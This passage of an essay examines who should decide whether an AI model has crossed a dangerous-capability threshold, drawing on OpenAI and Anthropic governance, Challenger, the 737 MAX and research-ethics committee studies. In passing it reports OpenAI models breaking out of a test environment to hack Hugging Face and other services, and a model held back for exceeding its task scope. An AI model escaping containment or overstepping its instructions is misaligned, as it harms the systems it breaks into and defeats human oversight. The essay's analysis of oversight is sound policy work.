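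The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, had better data on failures. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that it analysed firms' own records of more than one million changes made in 2019. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that change boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that the regulator suggested the boards might work more as "flight control" than as a safety check. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that at some firms the board had never rejected a change. As with institutional review boards, approval rates like these don't prove that the boards are useless.

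The same review gives some support to each side. Emergency changes, which firms make quickly, caused incidents 1.5% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones, according to Pinsent Masons. Fast changes need not be careless, then, although the regulator thought firms might be more alert to risk in an emergency. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had more successful changes, as Regulation Tomorrow reports. "Governance" covers much more than a board, but this finding is some evidence against leaving everything to the engineers.

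The biggest difference from AI is what a failure looks like. When a software change fails in DORA's sense, the service degrades, somebody notices, and an elite team restores it within an hour. If a developer misses a threshold crossing, there may be no symptoms until someone uses the model to do harm. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back instructions the model has already given to a user, or copies of a model it has published. Learning from small, quickly fixed mistakes therefore works much better for preventing website outages than for preventing the use of a model to build biological weapons.

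The finding about high-risk changes in *Accelerate* is probably the most relevant one, because a threshold decision is a rare, high-stakes review, not a signature on every line of code. Software teams that needed outside approval only for high-risk changes did not perform significantly better or worse. The studies are a good argument against sending every routine test result to a committee, and a decent one for checking a model often during training, while each change in its abilities is still small, instead of assessing months of changes in one review at the end. They provide little reason to remove the committee from the final decision.

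### OpenAI's reorganisation in July and August 2026

OpenAI made a version of the local-knowledge argument when it reorganised its safety staff in the summer of 2026. It was losing Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work included evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

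Chen argued that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. There is a good case for this. A team that first sees a model shortly before launch can ask for more safeguards or a delay only after the company has spent the money and perhaps announced a date. Someone who works alongside the researchers can question the training data or ask for a new test while it is still easy to change course. Holmes made a similar argument in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, when OpenAI moved researchers from its disbanded superalignment team into the wider research arm. The team had studied how to control AI more capable than people, and Holmes contrasted the new arrangement with keeping its researchers isolated.

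Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen and the critics could both be right, because a safety team can shape a model better when it works closely with researchers, but can say no more easily when it is independent. Independence matters more for a threshold decision, since the people making it have to tell the company something it may not want to hear.

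In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The timing attracted attention because OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One source told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

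OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left as head of preparedness. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by August 18, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

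The two accounts agree that specialists lead the work on each risk and that Scandinaro no longer runs preparedness. They disagree about whether those specialists still form one team. In a single team, someone can compare a worrying cyber result with a worrying result on self-improvement and notice that together they are worse than either alone. If the specialists are split up, OpenAI has gained expertise close to each model but may have nobody who sees all the results together. Ordinary engineers did not gain a vote in either account, and no change to the formal powers of the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive was reported.

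OpenAI made its provisional finding that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold in August, after these changes. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. The new arrangement therefore did not prevent a finding that could hurt the company, but this was an easy test, because the danger is hard to deny once a model has hacked several companies. TNW reports that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. Neither the engineers closest to the models nor the central team noticed in time, which should worry people on both sides.

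### Builders judging their own work

One objection is that engineers would be deciding whether their own project must stop. Peer review answers part of this objection. An engineer who did not train the model can check the work of one who did, as DORA recommends for software, and a company could require that reviewer to come from a different team. But review by a colleague on the same training run would add little, because both engineers share a deadline and perhaps a bonus.

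A better reply is that a committee can be biased too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, who also have reason to want the next model released. And if the engineers who write the committee's report are biased, the committee inherits their bias in a form that is harder to see. This is a fair argument that a committee doesn't guarantee impartiality, but it doesn't show that engineers are impartial. A committee member still has less at stake in any one model than its builders do, and can at least demand another test.

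Asking many engineers helps only if they form their views separately. A hundred engineers who have read the same optimistic message from their research lead may all make the same mistake. A company also needs a way to turn their observations into a decision. For example, when Anthropic surveyed staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, it used their answers as evidence rather than as the decision itself.

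Engineers must also be able to say what they know without losing their jobs. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He says this happened shortly before he was due to give a presentation on the subject to the company's leaders. These are allegations, but they may still discourage employees at other AI companies from speaking up. Engineers who do speak up may be overruled, as managers overruled those who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

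The case for letting engineers decide is therefore strongest for abilities they see in their daily work, such as automating research, where a written report would leave out much of what they know, and weakest for biology, where few of them could recognise a dangerous answer. The engineers would also have to notice that the model had crossed a threshold while the company could still contain it, because a first mistake could kill thousands of people before they had a chance to learn from it.

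## The case for a named executive, and who may overrule whom

Engineers and committees can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company still has to decide what to do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have broadly similar processes, in which staff and committees advise one or two executives who make the decision.

### One person who answers for the result

A group can make a decision that none of its members feels responsible for. After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) complained that senior bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". From 2016, regulators made banks assign each major responsibility to a named senior manager, whom the regulators could punish personally. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000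 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

A named executive can also end an argument that a split committee could prolong by always asking for one more test. Asking may be sensible once or twice, but if staff keep using the model inside the company while the committee waits for results, the company has in effect decided to carry on.

An executive can act on a finding as well as announce it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy, and oversees whether the policy gets enough resources. A committee that could only write to that officer would have less power over what the company does.

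Someone also has to weigh risk against benefit. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and no measurement can settle how much help for medical researchers is worth a slightly higher chance of an attack. Engineers have no special authority on that question, which is a reason to let executives decide whether to deploy a model, but not whether it has crossed a threshold. An executive who makes both decisions may let the wish to release a model influence the finding about what it can do, because announcing that a model is below a threshold is easier than announcing that it is above one and the company will release it anyway.

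Accountability is also weaker than in banking, where a regulator can fine the individual. California's SB 53 provides for penalties against the developer. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state could win without establishing which person made the mistake.

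Outsiders also need to see an executive's reasoning before they can hold anyone to it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI has not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anthropic has a better rule for one kind of decision. If it deploys a high-risk model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The executives who approve the report will often be judging their own decisions, but the rule does require them to put their reasoning in writing.

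### The same person answers for revenue

The main objection to this arrangement is that a chief executive also has to raise money, keep customers and stay ahead of competitors. A false alarm hurts this quarter's results, while a missed crossing may do no visible harm for years, if ever.

OpenAI has recently acted against its short-term interests. It slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold (Axios, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). Later in September, it held back the next Astra model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, 2026). Executives who cared only about revenue would probably have found reasons to release both on time.

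These cases were comparatively easy, though, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI's models had already broken into other companies' systems that summer. A harder case would be a model that behaves perfectly for almost every customer but would help one of them make a pathogen. Holding that model back would bring little commercial benefit, and few people outside the company would know that it had faced a decision.

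Anthropic reduces the conflict by giving the decision to both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer has a veto if both must agree before the company goes ahead, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can break the tie. Anthropic should settle which rule applies before the two disagree about a real model.

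### The one-way veto

In the United States, federal law limits how a research institution's executives can overrule its institutional review board (IRB). Under 45 CFR 46.112, officials may review and block research that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not approved. A university president who wants a study's grant money therefore cannot let the study proceed without the board's approval.

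A study therefore needs two approvals. Suppose that the committee and the chief executive would each wrongly clear one dangerous model in five, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must agree to clear a model, only one dangerous model in twenty-five gets through. If the chief executive can ignore the committee, as many as one in five could get through. But requiring both to agree also holds back more harmless models. If each would wrongly hold back one harmless model in ten, 19% would be held back instead of 10%.

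The real gain would be smaller, because the committee and the chief executive read the same report and would tend to make the same mistakes. But the remaining errors are mostly false alarms, which the company can discover and correct with more testing.

Applied to a threshold decision, the rule would let an executive treat a model as dangerous when the committee thought it safe, but not the reverse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such protection, since leadership can decide without the group. Anthropic has no such rule for threshold decisions either, and its executives receive their colleagues' criticisms but may go ahead despite them. Anthropic does use a one-way rule for a smaller question. If any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public version of a Risk Report omits too much, the report counts as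 significantly redacted, which can trigger an outside review.

A committee with a veto might use it too often. Institutional review boards (IRBs) have been accused of this, and a company would struggle to survive if its committee refused everything. Federal rules partly address the problem by requiring an IRB that rejects a study to give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. An AI company could require the same of its committee and let the board of directors, but not the chief executive, overturn a refusal.

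The veto would also be weak if the chief executive could replace the people who held it, as OpenAI's leadership can when the Safety Advisory Group's one-year terms end. Universities have a similar power over their IRBs, since federal law lets them appoint the members.

### The boards above the executives

Both companies have directors who can restrain the executives. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee can halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company board's meetings.

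In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a more conventional corporate structure. In those agreements, OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Kolter described the committee's powers more mildly, saying it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper".

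The committee reportedly cleared Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI had already concluded that the model met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, so the committee's decision was about deployment and safeguards. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the more worrying case, in which executives wrongly decide that a model is below a threshold and the directors must catch the error.

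Paul Christiano joined the committee shortly after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a docile overseer would probably not choose someone who says this in public. But one member can be outvoted. Christiano also wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify from outside.

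Anthropic's directors usually hear of individual decisions only afterwards, but they must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose those changes. If they did not need the board's approval, they could reword a threshold and then find that a model had not crossed it.

### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch. They feared that the unusually cold weather in the forecast would keep the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly. Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight.

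Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told the vice president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat" and put on a management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it could launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

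The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials with the final say didn't know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

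NASA's senior officials had clear authority over the launch, but this did not help, because managers one level down had settled the disagreement before the officials could hear of it. Anthropic's rule that internal criticisms must go to the executives and the board along with the Risk Report is a good safeguard against this, provided they receive the criticisms themselves and not a summary saying that "concerns were addressed."

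The engineers could have made a stronger case. Before the launch, people compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The commission looked at all the flights and found that O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. A good independent reviewer might have asked for data from the undamaged flights, but nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

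The burden of proof also shifted during the evening. Thiokol's engineers were used to having to show that a launch was safe, but they later testified that they had felt pressed to prove this one unsafe, which they couldn't do with the data they had. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out a crossing. This practice requires proof of safety, as the engineers expected, but an executive under pressure could shift the burden again by asking for proof of danger.

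### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Challenger case, managers overruled the engineers. Boeing's employees had more formal power than those engineers, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing. Selected employees checked parts of the aircraft for the FAA while Boeing paid them.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had been warned by a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Safety guidelines assumed that pilots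 would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

Commercial pressure on the project was intense. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. Drawing attention to MCAS could have made it more likely that they would need that training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

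An engineer can have the knowledge and formal authority to object and still keep quiet because the company controls their career. The FAA's central reviewers did not do much better. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions at Boeing's request, even though the managers worked for the government, not Boeing.

Both cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Managers also overrule engineers who turn out to be wrong, but commissions don't investigate launches that go well. The two inquiries are therefore weak evidence of how often an executive should defer to a worried engineer. They are better evidence of how information fails to reach decision-makers. In both cases, somebody inside knew enough to raise the alarm, and the officials with the final say did not hear all of it.

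### Who checks AI self-improvement?

An AI company probably faces the most pressure when it assesses a model's capacity for AI self-improvement. A model that speeds up research helps the company build the next one, but a finding that the model had reached the Critical threshold could halt development.

OpenAI has relied heavily on its own judgment about AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that in the safety document for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organisation had evaluated. SecureBio and the US government's AI testing centre had examined the model's biological abilities, and three outside organisations had examined its cyber abilities.

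The post also argues that the threshold is too high and too vague to bind anyone. A model reaches it either by becoming a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to stop. Anthropic's threshold, by comparison, requires a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI also hasn't defined how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, so whoever makes the decision has a lot of room to conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached.

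The proposed remedy is to stop when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, which an independent body could check. This line would be harder to argue away, although the post acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary. An outside body would still need the company's private records and help from its engineers, who see the effect on research first. But an outside check would add most when the ability in question is speeding up research, because the engineers and their chief executive all benefit from faster research.

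### What happens to people who object

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

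The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

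OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the researchers may have broken a reasonable rule while acting in good faith. But the three fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the engineer's safest course is to tell evaluators less.

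SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against some employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors quarterly on the reports it receives.

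SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who notices a dangerous ability while fixing a training bug may fall outside the definition, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR in its list of who can receive protected reports.

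Anthropic's own rules let any staff member report a possible breach of the safety policy to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks the executives followed every step and still misread the evidence has no breach to report.

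## Whether review committees reach the same answer

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI company's decision-makers misread their evidence, because only one group judges it. Research ethics committees are easier to check. Researchers who run a trial at many hospitals have often needed approval from each hospital's committee, and a few have sent the same application to several committees just to compare the answers. If committees with the same rules and application reach different conclusions, the difference must come from the committees.

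### One protocol, many boards

In the best-known experiment, from 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three protocols to the institutional review boards (IRBs) of 32 major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 of the boards reviewed them. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form, all of them deliberate. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards varied in their judgments, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but didn't consistently identify the same defects.

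The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not part of an IRB's responsibility. If other boards took the same view, some of the approvals reflect a disagreement about the board's role rather than a failure to notice the flaws. An AI company's committee could divide in the same way. Some members might think they should judge whether a test was good enough to reveal a dangerous ability, while others accepted the test and looked only at the score.

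*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman et al., 2001) compared how the boards of sixteen hospitals handled the same protocol, for a trial of two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent. Five let researchers obtain consent by telephone, and three let them enrol prisoners. The approved consent forms ranged from an eighth-grade to a first-year university reading level. All sixteen hospitals took part in the trial, so the study shows how much boards differ over the conditions of approval, but reveals little about how often one board rejects what another approves.

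In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described taking one observational study to 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members decide without a full meeting. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 required full review. One site exempted it from review, although it did not qualify for an exemption, and another rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. These requests are more worrying than the exemption or the rejection, because review boards exist to protect participants.

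### How much agreement is due to chance

Counting how often committees agree can be misleading, because two committees that both give the same answer to most applications will often agree by chance. Suppose two committees review the same 100 applications, and each asks for changes to 80 and rejects 20. If each picked its 20 rejections at random, without reading the applications, both would ask for changes to about 64 (100 × 0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject about four (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on about 68.

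A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the level expected from chance and divides it by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two committees agreed on 84 applications, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the committees agree on every application and 0 when they agree no more often than the lottery would.

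In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) used kappa to measure agreement among three committees in the English Midlands that all reviewed the same 18 applications over a year. One committee led on each application and sent the applicant its decision. The other two received the application among their ordinary work, not marked as a dummy, though members may sometimes have guessed. A committee could approve an application, ask for changes or more information, reject it, or find that it fell outside the committee's remit.

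The three committees gave the same answer on 11 of the 18 applications, and two of the three agreed on another six. On the remaining application, one committee rejected it, another asked for changes or more information, and the third decided it was outside its remit. Overall, one committee rejected five applications, while the others rejected two each.

To calculate kappa, Angell and colleagues counted the only outright approval as a request for changes. On that basis, any two committees agreed about 76% of the time. But they asked for changes so often that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. Kappa was therefore only 0.286, which Angell and colleagues described as "slight" agreement. Because there were so few applications, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from −0.06, slightly worse than chance, to 0.73, which most researchers would call good.

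Correcting for chance agreement matters even more for threshold decisions if most models are well below most thresholds. Two committees that each cleared 19 models in 20 at random would agree about 90% of the time but would rarely flag the same model as dangerous. A company checking its committee's reliability should look at the close cases, since it would learn little from the easy ones.

### Verdicts and reasons

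Committees disagree more about what researchers must change before a study starts than about whether it may go ahead. Edwards and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2007 and found 26 reports of discrepancies between committees, only five of which involved some committees approving what others rejected. A researcher who has to write six versions of a consent form can reasonably complain, but participants may be equally safe under all of them.

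Much of this disagreement is also about issues that don't arise in threshold decisions. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) compared the 54 letters that the three Midlands committees wrote about their 18 shared applications. The letters raised problems with informed consent most often, followed by scientific design and the care of participants. Informed consent isn't at issue when a committee decides whether a model can find flaws in a browser. The disagreements over scientific design are a better guide, because an AI committee also has to judge whether the evidence can support the conclusion.

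England's Health Research Authority, which oversees 67 ethics committees, has tested their consistency. In an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate, it sends an already reviewed application to about twenty committees and compares the minutes of their meetings. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two rounds. In one, fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They raised 130 different themes, only eight of which were raised by at least half the committees. Nine committees asked for changes and six rejected the trial, and Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some had been harsher than others.

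The exercise was somewhat artificial. The committees knew it was a test, which seems to have led some to comment too much and others surprisingly little. They also couldn't put questions to the researchers, so they may have rejected a trial they would have approved after a short conversation.

For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted the same trial to 12 committees, whose members didn't know their decisions would be compared. They did this with the Health Research Authority's help. The trial would test whether premature babies should continue to be fed during blood transfusions, and it would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees raised concerns about the opt-out. The researchers gave them all standardised answers and kept the opt-out. Nine of the 12 committees eventually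 approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

| Shared application | Committees | Verdicts | Average share of a committee's themes that at least half the committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 rejected | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 rejected | 35% |
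| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 32% |

Trace and Kolstoe calculated the shares in the last column for all three applications. On average, about two-thirds or more of what a committee discussed did not interest most other committees reading the same application. Over the first twenty or so rounds of Shared Ethical Debate, the committees' verdicts became more consistent, but their reasons still varied widely.

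The premature-baby trial is the most informative of the three for AI companies. Correspondence settled most of the committees' concerns, including a dispute about how the information sheet described the benefits of taking part, but it didn't settle the question of principle. Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on that question. Anthropic had similar trouble with the wording of its automated-research threshold.

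Differences in reasoning matter more for AI than for a single medical trial, because the next model will usually be stronger. Suppose two committees clear a model, one because it scored below the warning level on a biology test and the other because outside experts watched it work and were unimpressed. If the next model scores above the warning level and the experts are still unimpressed, the first committee will have to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, and the second will not.

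### Local precedent

Committees might disagree because their members hold different values, or because they have decided different cases in the past. Laura Stark observed meetings of institutional review boards (IRBs) for *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) and found that members judge a new study by comparing it with studies they have already decided on. She calls these earlier decisions local precedents.

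Suppose one university's review board let a researcher interview teenagers without their parents' permission, while the board at a nearby university required permission in its first such case. Each board will probably give the next researcher the same answer it gave before, and can fairly say that it treats like cases alike. But the boards don't see each other's decisions, so a difference that arose from who happened to attend one meeting can last for years.

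*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* summarises interviews with members of Swedish animal ethics committees. The interviews suggested that a committee's traditions, its members' personal views and the hierarchy among them influenced its decisions. Committees that share an employer can also differ. One hospital compared seven of its own review panels, which all followed the same regulations, and found only partial agreement. The panels agreed more as their members gained experience, although the comparison used only a small number of protocols.

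Precedent is least helpful when a committee faces a new question. Sara Huston, a geneticist who studies how IRBs handle genomic data, says in *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit* that "old guidelines are hard to fit into new questions", and each board has to work out its own answer. AI companies are often in this position. The first time a committee decides how much a human expert may help a model before the model's success stops counting, it has no earlier case to consult, and its answer will probably guide the next several decisions.

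American regulators responded to inconsistency between boards mainly by reducing the number of boards that review each study. The National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies* summarises a workshop where Stark discussed why boards reach different conclusions. At the time, the government was proposing a single IRB for each multi-site study. Since January 2018 the National Institutes of Health has required a single IRB for most of the American multi-site research it funds. The rule spares researchers from contradictory instructions, but two similar studies can still go to different boards and get different answers. Comparisons like Green's, which would reveal those differences, have become harder to make.

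Other reformers want boards to record their precedents. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that institutions compile summaries of past cases, so that a change of members doesn't substantially change the outcome. In 2015 the bioethicist Robert Klitzman proposed publishing IRB decisions as a kind of case law, according to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Ethics Outside the Box*. By 2021 Seykora and colleagues were piloting ways to summarise decisions for later use. Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions* reports that a research group called AEREO wants to make such summaries searchable and hopes institutions will eventually share them. These projects are too new to show whether written precedents make boards agree more.

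### Agreement is not accuracy

Boards can agree and still be wrong. In Silverman's lung trial, federal regulations listed the basic elements that every consent form had to contain, so the boards' decisions could be checked against a right answer. Only three of the 16 approved forms contained all the elements. Six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. Two of those boards picked at random would have a 65% chance of both having approved an incomplete form, and a 2.5% chance of both having approved a complete one.

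Agreement inside a board is even weaker evidence. A 1984 study found that one hospital's institutional review board decided unanimously in 97% of cases. Members hear the same discussion and know the same precedents, so their unanimity mostly shows that they have learned to work together.

Having someone else review the same evidence is a better way to judge the quality of a board's decision than counting how many boards agreed, although the second reviewers can be wrong too. In the 1990s, a presidential committee investigating radiation experiments on people re-examined 125 research protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded. Two reviewers rated each protocol from 1, for no ethical concerns, to 5, for serious ones. They gave 14% of the protocols a 4 or a 5, and every one of those studies posed more than minimal risk.

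Agreement between committees doesn't show whether review protects anyone. In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American IRBs. The studies described how boards were organised, how they worked and how much they varied, but not how well they protected research participants. The wider literature has the same gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* includes 61 studies that examined variation between committees, but only 26 that compared a committee's performance with existing standards or legislation.

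People who take part in review generally believe that it works. In the 1970s, Bradford Gray and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 researchers and 800 board members at 61 American institutions. Between 96% and 99% of each group agreed that review had protected the rights and welfare of research subjects at least to some extent. The boards changed consent more often than anything else, but when Gray and colleagues compared consent forms from before and after the changes, the new versions were not significantly easier to read or more complete. The boards may have protected people in other ways, for instance by discouraging bad proposals.

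An AI company could check its committee's accuracy more directly than an IRB can check its own. The company can keep a model it cleared last year and retest it with better elicitation. If the retest shows that the model was over the threshold all along, the committee missed a crossing, even if every member agreed at the time and no harm followed. A result below the threshold would be less conclusive, since the new tests might miss the same ability. But over several years the company would learn whether its committee tended to err in one direction, which nobody has established for IRBs.

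### Steadiness within a company, divergence between companies

A single review board at an AI company can still contradict its earlier decisions. Stark's findings are mildly encouraging, because a standing committee that remembers its decisions should be fairly consistent. But if OpenAI replaced most of its Safety Advisory Group when the one-year terms ended, the group would lose much of that memory unless it had recorded its reasons.

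A company could measure its committee's consistency with the method Angell and colleagues used. Staff would take the evidence on an earlier model, disguise it by changing the name and some details, and include it in the committee's ordinary work. If the committee reached a different conclusion, it would have to explain whether it had learned something or just changed its mind. The company could also give the same file to two halves of the committee and compare their answers before the halves met. A committee that makes only a few decisions a year would need a long time to produce a meaningful kappa, but even one unexplained reversal would be worth knowing about.

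A committee that follows precedent can repeat its mistakes. If it once accepted a weak test as proof of safety, it may keep accepting that test, and the repetition will make the mistake look like a policy. The company should therefore review old precedents whenever models start scoring near the maximum on a test or someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

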